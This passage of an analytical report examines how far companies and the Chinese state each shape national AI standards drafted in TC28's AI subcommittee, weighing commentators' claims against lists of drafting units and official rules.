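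CESI has combined drafting and testing for AI servers as well. In 2021 it developed an association standard for measuring server performance, followed by an international one through the engineering association IEEE. By December 2023 it was turning this work into a national standard. It also built a testing tool, AISBench, for these standards. The server makers Huawei, Inspur and Sugon took part, as did NVIDIA, whose dominance other TC28 standards are meant to reduce.

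### Limits on the companies

State priorities limit what companies can propose or put into a standard. The AI subcommittee works mainly from the 2024 guidelines of MIIT and three other agencies. But the subcommittee helped MIIT prepare those guidelines, as SESEC reported while they were still in draft. Its member companies may therefore have had some influence over the guidelines they work from, although SESEC does not mention any company's contribution.

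SAC can also refuse to allow a national standard on a subject that a company cares about. In 2023, it allowed only an industry standard when it judged that a proposal was mainly about using AI in a particular industry. The rule affected computer vision most, and so presumably companies like SenseTime and Megvii. SAC seems to have loosened the rule since then, at least for guidance documents. By July 2025, the subcommittee had national standards projects on large models for power companies, steelmakers and ports.

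The harmfulness criterion is the clearest case of state policy in the text of GB/T 45288. SESEC says the series supports two sets of government rules, one on synthetic content and one on generative AI services. The rules on generative AI services already require providers to uphold core socialist values. A drafting unit would have had little chance of removing that phrase from the standard, and Chinese companies had to meet the requirement anyway. Still, the phrase appears in an informative annex, which gives guidance rather than binding requirements, although the main text refers testers to that annex for the scoring method.

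### What would prove influence

Successive drafts are the most useful evidence. If a company asked for a change and the next version contained it, that would be a good sign of influence, especially if other companies had wanted something different. Comparing drafts doesn't show who wanted a change, but the drafting group's table of comments and replies could show who requested it and why the group accepted it. The table covers only requests made during consultation, however, and by then the drafting units have had months to settle the text among themselves.

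CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both the draft and final versions of a generative AI safety standard from TC260, the cybersecurity committee. CSET's introduction to the final version, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), notes that this version has much more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The standard therefore looks stricter, rather than watered down by companies, but CSET does not identify who asked for the additions. No similar comparison has come to light for a TC28 AI standard.

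Some traces of earlier versions remain, though. In December 2023 the titles of the three parts of GB/T 45288 still referred to "pre-trained models", which was changed to "large-scale models" before publication. The new term is broader and was already popular with the public, so almost anyone could have suggested it.

An association standard that companies or CESI wrote before a national project began can serve as the project's first draft. The closer the national text is to the older one, the more influence the earlier writers had. For a national standard on managing AI risk, however, the subcommittee's secretariat decided that the existing association standard was too limited and planned a completely new text.

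A declared patent would be strong evidence that a standard requires a particular company's technology. Part 2 carries only the usual notice that patents may exist, and a set of test methods is unlikely to have a declared patent. Standards for connecting chips are more likely to have one.

The generative AI risk standard would be a good first case to study because Alibaba Cloud's part in the early draft is on record and the draft started from an international document. Researchers could compare the two texts to identify what Alibaba Cloud changed, then see how much of it the other members kept.

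## What commentators say about industry influence

Commentators disagree about whether companies or the state have more influence over Chinese AI standards. Most base their claims on laws, policy papers and interviews, so the drafting lists provide an independent check on some of those claims.

### Companies lead and the state guides

In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Junhua Zhu (2024) writes that standards work in China is "practically outsourced to the private sector". Zhu calls it an oversimplification to assume, as many Europeans do, that the government gives orders on standards and private companies obey. In Zhu's account, the state's role changes as the work proceeds. It first acts as a catalyst by issuing plans and policies, then supports companies by setting up technical committees and opening up research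 resources, and later supervises them by limiting what standards can contain and policing the market.

Zhu's main evidence is the claim that the drafters are all academic research institutes or private enterprises, which is wrong. The drafters of GB/T 45288.2 include state-owned power, telecoms and railway companies and the state broadcaster. That standard came out six months after Zhu's paper, but the terminology standard dates from 2022, and its drafters include a district government's data office. CESI, which is listed first among the drafters of both standards, is called a research institute but belongs to the industry ministry.

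Zhu also states that CESI's name is on all AI standards in force, but the covers of national standards name SAMR and SAC, and under SAMR's 2022 Measures the issuing body holds the copyright. Zhu may have been thinking of CESI's work as secretariat, since he later writes in the same paper that the state is responsible for publishing national standards. The mistake matters because SAC acts as a check on the drafters and can still reject a text that CESI and the companies have agreed on.

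The broader point still holds after these corrections. Companies make up 74% of the drafting units of the testing standard, and Alibaba Cloud staff were the main drafters of at least one recent proposal, on generative AI risk. But "outsourced" is too strong, because a ministry's institute runs the secretariat, drafts alongside the companies and later tests their products.

Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2025), in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, took the argument further by studying 38 policy documents. They found five by searching a legal database linked to Peking University for the term "AI standardisation", then added relevant policies that these documents referred to. They read the documents in Chinese and sorted the relevant passages into four policy goals and six tools for reaching them. Nineteen documents supported taking Chinese standards abroad, and 18 supported "marketisation",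 meaning a larger role for companies and markets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the state's role is shrinking in relative terms and now consists mainly of coordination and guidance.

A study like this shows what officials say they want, but not who writes the standards. "Firm-led and state-guided" is a principle in the 2024 guidelines from MIIT and three other agencies, so finding it in the documents does not show that committees work that way. The 18 mentions are not independent, because the researchers found most of the documents by following references from one to another. Counting documents also gives a CESI white paper the same weight as a law, and some of the 38 have little to do with AI, such as telecommunications regulations from 2000. Zhu and colleagues accept that document analysis alone is not enough. Because interviews in China are difficult for foreign-based scholars working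 on politically sensitive topics, Zhu and colleagues looked instead at how the country's AI sector is organised.

That part of the study has better evidence, including a case where Baidu led the drafting of China's first two standards for self-driving buses. These were association standards, however, and SAC and two ministries supported the alliance that guided the work. The case fits the phrase "firm-led and state-guided" well but provides little evidence about TC28.

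Zhu and colleagues also expect government-led standards to set basic requirements and market-based ones to help companies compete. GB/T 45288 only partly fits this division, because its third part is a national standard that grades services suppliers compete to sell.

### The state inside the companies

Tim Rühlig (2021), in *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards*, argues that the Chinese economy is too "state-permeated" for truly private standard-setting, even for association standards, which are independent of the state on paper. According to Rühlig, some of the most important association standards owed a lot to state-owned companies, private "national champions" with close ties to the party-state, and former ministries that had become industry associations. If he is right, a long list of private companies among a standard's drafters is not evidence that the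 drafting was independent of the state.

In *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, later testimony to a US congressional commission, Rühlig (2023) described China's reforms since 2015 as a change from a "state-controlled" system to a "state-centric" one. He cited a survey in which European companies rated Chinese state institutions as the most important participants in the committees they sat on. Research institutes and state-owned companies came next, well ahead of private Chinese companies. He also reported that private companies employed 28% of registered standardisation experts in China, state-owned companies 25%, research institutions 14% and government agencies 6%.

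Private companies are a minority in these figures but still the largest single group. The survey records the impressions of foreign companies, which may see little of what Chinese companies arrange among themselves. Both sets of figures cover all industries, and private companies seem to be more prominent in AI. At least a dozen of the 57 companies on the testing standard's list belong to state-owned groups, so private ones make up at most 58% of the 77 units. The true share is probably lower, because ownership is not always obvious. Hikvision's controlling shareholder, for example, is a state-owned defence electronics group. The comparison is also rough, since a drafting unit may employ one registered expert or fifty.

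Zhu and colleagues object that Western writers exaggerate the Chinese state's power, citing Rühlig's "state-centric" label as an example. The dispute is largely about emphasis, because both sides accept that companies supply expertise and that the state keeps a guiding role. *China's rise as a standards power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, combines the two views, reporting that private-sector experts now drive much of the work while state institutions keep formal leadership. It treats the reforms as a way to strengthen the state-centred system. At the other extreme, Gong and Zhang claim that China has achieved "complete alignment with international practices", which is hard to reconcile with a state agency that approves every project and issues every national standard.

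The two views differ most on what happens when companies and the state want different things. On Rühlig's view, the companies should usually give way. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2021), a Chinese standards official told him that higher standards were "a national requirement and not a matter of company decisions". This was one official's comment on product quality in general. In TC28's AI work, the poor reception of the draft for a single programming model suggests that participants can object even to a project that serves the state's aim of reducing dependence on NVIDIA.

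Companies seem to have less influence over political content. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers of generative AI do not generally share the authorities' interest in social stability, yet the harmfulness scoring in GB/T 45288.2 includes core socialist values.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, write that the science and industry ministries generally prefer a lighter touch on AI, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, favours stricter control. They find that the party leadership sets the general direction but does not seem to intervene in the details of AI policy. They also write that companies lobby directly and have people on standards bodies, giving the example of TC260, the cybersecurity committee, rather than TC28. Their account is mostly about regulations, but it suggests that companies in TC28 may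 have an ally in MIIT, the industry ministry, which helps lead the committee.

In April 2026, CESI brought together more than 30 senior figures and experts in Beijing, from companies including Huawei, Alibaba, iFlytek and SenseTime, to discuss international AI standards. Officials from MIIT, SAMR and the commerce ministry also came. According to SESEC, CESI presented the national strategy, Huawei reported on the work of the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and Alibaba covered AI agents at the IETF, which develops internet standards. Zhu and Rühlig could both cite this meeting, because a state institute called it and presented the overall plan but relied on the companies to report on some of the technical work.

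Ding, Triolo and Sacks raised a different concern in DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018). They warned that if Chinese officials and experts succeeded in shaping international AI standards, policy might tilt towards government-driven technical organisations, and independent civil society groups would have less of a voice. This conditional warning was about international standards, so TC28's lists cannot confirm it.

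The lists of drafting units show how little civil society takes part in drafting within China. The 77 units listed for the testing standard include no consumer organisation or independent campaign group; the closest is a trade association. Yet the standard sets out how to score a model's answers for harm, including bias, a subject that such groups discuss a lot in other countries. Consumer and campaign groups would be absent whether companies or the state dominated the drafting.

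### Large companies and small ones

Zhu also argues that the largest companies gain power over smaller ones through the "national AI team", a group of companies that the government began to select in 2017. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek were the first members. SenseTime joined in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, and by 2022 the team had 23 members. Zhu describes all 23 as private enterprises, although the paper's chart of the team includes China Mobile, which is state-owned.

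Each member builds an open platform for one use of AI, such as self-driving cars for Baidu or medical imaging for Tencent. The government helps with resources that are hard to get otherwise. Baidu received space to test vehicles, Tencent received public medical data, and Alibaba received data on city infrastructure. The members in turn offer smaller companies data, software tools and computing power. A small company that builds its product with these tools may find it expensive to switch later. The platform's methods can then become a de facto standard, which companies follow because everyone else does, without a committee vote.

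Zhu and colleagues describe how a leading company could benefit if its association standard later becomes a national one. The company and the users of its platform would already know how to comply, while everyone else would have to adapt. Zhu and colleagues give no example of this in TC28.

The lists partly support the argument. At least ten of the 23 members, or companies in their groups, are drafting units of the testing standard. But membership is not required. Ant, the highest-placed company, is not on the team, and neither is the start-up Baichuan, which is 27th. Platforms can also create competitors. Zhu and colleagues report that key figures at more than 30 self-driving companies once worked with Apollo, Baidu's platform.

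Zhu cites the 2022 revision of the Anti-Monopoly Law, which covers anti-competitive behaviour that relies on technology, as a check on the companies' influence, but gives no case in which the authorities used it against a team member over a standard. Zhu and colleagues add that the AI Industrial Alliance, an association founded by the state institute CAICT, watches for anti-competitive practices and brings smaller companies into standards work. They concede that the leading companies may share less than they promise and could become monopolies with government backing. Competition law would also be hard to use against influence in a drafting group, because a company that persuades 76 other organisations to accept a definition that suits it has not necessarily abused a dominant position.

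### When customers ask for a voluntary standard

SESEC's warning about market access is based mainly on one standard, GB/T 46347, which SAC published in October 2025. Assessors use it to judge how well an organisation manages AI risks, including discrimination, biased data, invasion of privacy and deepfakes. They score six areas, from planning to review, and place the organisation on a scale from an initial level to an "optimization" level. SESEC expects European companies that work with state-affiliated or large private Chinese companies to receive requests for such assessments soon.

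According to Rühlig, China's 2021 national standardisation strategy calls for regulations, certification and public procurement to refer to standards more often. Ding, Triolo and Sacks observed in 2018 that domestic policy standards act "more like a form of regulation", because auditors can check companies against them even when they are not binding. CESI's whitelist of language models for state-owned companies is the closest thing to a documented case of this in TC28's field.

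SESEC gives no example of a tender that excluded a supplier for lacking a GB/T 46347 assessment. In the spring of 2026, CESI had only announced pilots. The state can also make a requirement binding more directly by issuing a mandatory standard, as it plans to do for the basic safety of AI agents. The forecast is plausible, but customers' demands could just as well differ between industries.

Even if the forecast comes true, Chinese drafting units might not gain much over foreign companies from this standard. It draws on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk that Europe has also adopted. SESEC therefore expects European companies that already have a compliance programme for the EU's AI Act to find a lot of overlap.

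### Chinese criticism and official rules

The best-documented Chinese criticism is Tian's 2017 complaint that companies had too little room to write their own standards. There is no known published Chinese complaint about overlong lists of drafters in AI standards, or about drafting units that contribute only their names, though some may exist. SAMR's 2019 plan to reform how recommended standards credit their drafters suggests officials saw some problem with the system.

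There is good reason to suspect that some organisations want the credit for drafting standards more than the work. Cui, Gao and Yu (2024) studied Chinese industrial companies from 1998 to 2013 and found that exports grew 8.6% more on average at companies that took part in setting standards than at others. They attribute this partly to the signal of quality that taking part sends to buyers. Buyers who read a standard's foreword get the same signal about every company it names, however much work each did. However, successful exporters may also be more likely to join drafting groups, and the data are from long before TC28 had an AI subcommittee.

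Rühlig reports that local public funding for standards work can reach 1 million yuan, and warns that such payments encourage companies to split their contributions into more submissions without improving their quality. Some authorities cap the payments, which limits this effect.

SAMR's Measures set no minimum or maximum size for a drafting group, so a list of 77 is allowed, and they reserve no places for consumers or small companies. The committee must ask consumer organisations for their views when it publishes the draft. Where no technical committee exists, the experts who review the draft must include consumers and representatives of the public interest. This does not apply to standards from TC28, whose membership falls under separate rules.

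Individuals and organisations left out of the drafting can still report problems and suggest changes through the national standards platform after publication, and the Measures encourage them to do so. The committee must normally review each standard within five years, so GB/T 45288 is due for review by early 2030, a long wait in a field where models change every few months. The Carnegie Endowment commentary warns that standards issued too early can lock an industry into particular technologies, and a slow review would make this worse.

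### Industry's weight outside China

Companies dominate standards work in other countries too. Rühlig reports that 93.6% of participants in global consortia that write standards for information and communication technology are commercial organisations. Consumer groups make up 3.8%, universities and research institutions 2.5%, and government agencies 0.2%. Companies make up a smaller share, 74%, of the drafting units for the Chinese testing standard. Universities and public research bodies make up a much larger share, 23%, and there are no consumer groups. Because consortium members and drafting units are different categories, only the large differences are meaningful.

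Voluntary standards can affect market access in Europe as well. The European Commission can ask standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law, and a product that meets the standard is then legally presumed to comply with that law. Companies can read in advance what effect such a standard has, whereas the Chinese requirements that SESEC describes would reach them through customers and assessment schemes. In the United States, nearly 300 accredited organisations write standards, some of which compete with each other, and the market chooses between them. The US government also budgeted $1.24 billion in 2023 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research and promotes American standards.

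China differs from Europe more in the state's role than in how many companies take part. In Europe, private organisations develop and publish the standards, even when the European Commission has requested them.

China discloses more than ISO/IEC does about who took part in drafting a standard. The foreword of an ISO/IEC standard names the committee that prepared it but not the companies whose employees did the drafting. This makes industry's share of the work harder to measure in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 than in the Chinese subcommittee.
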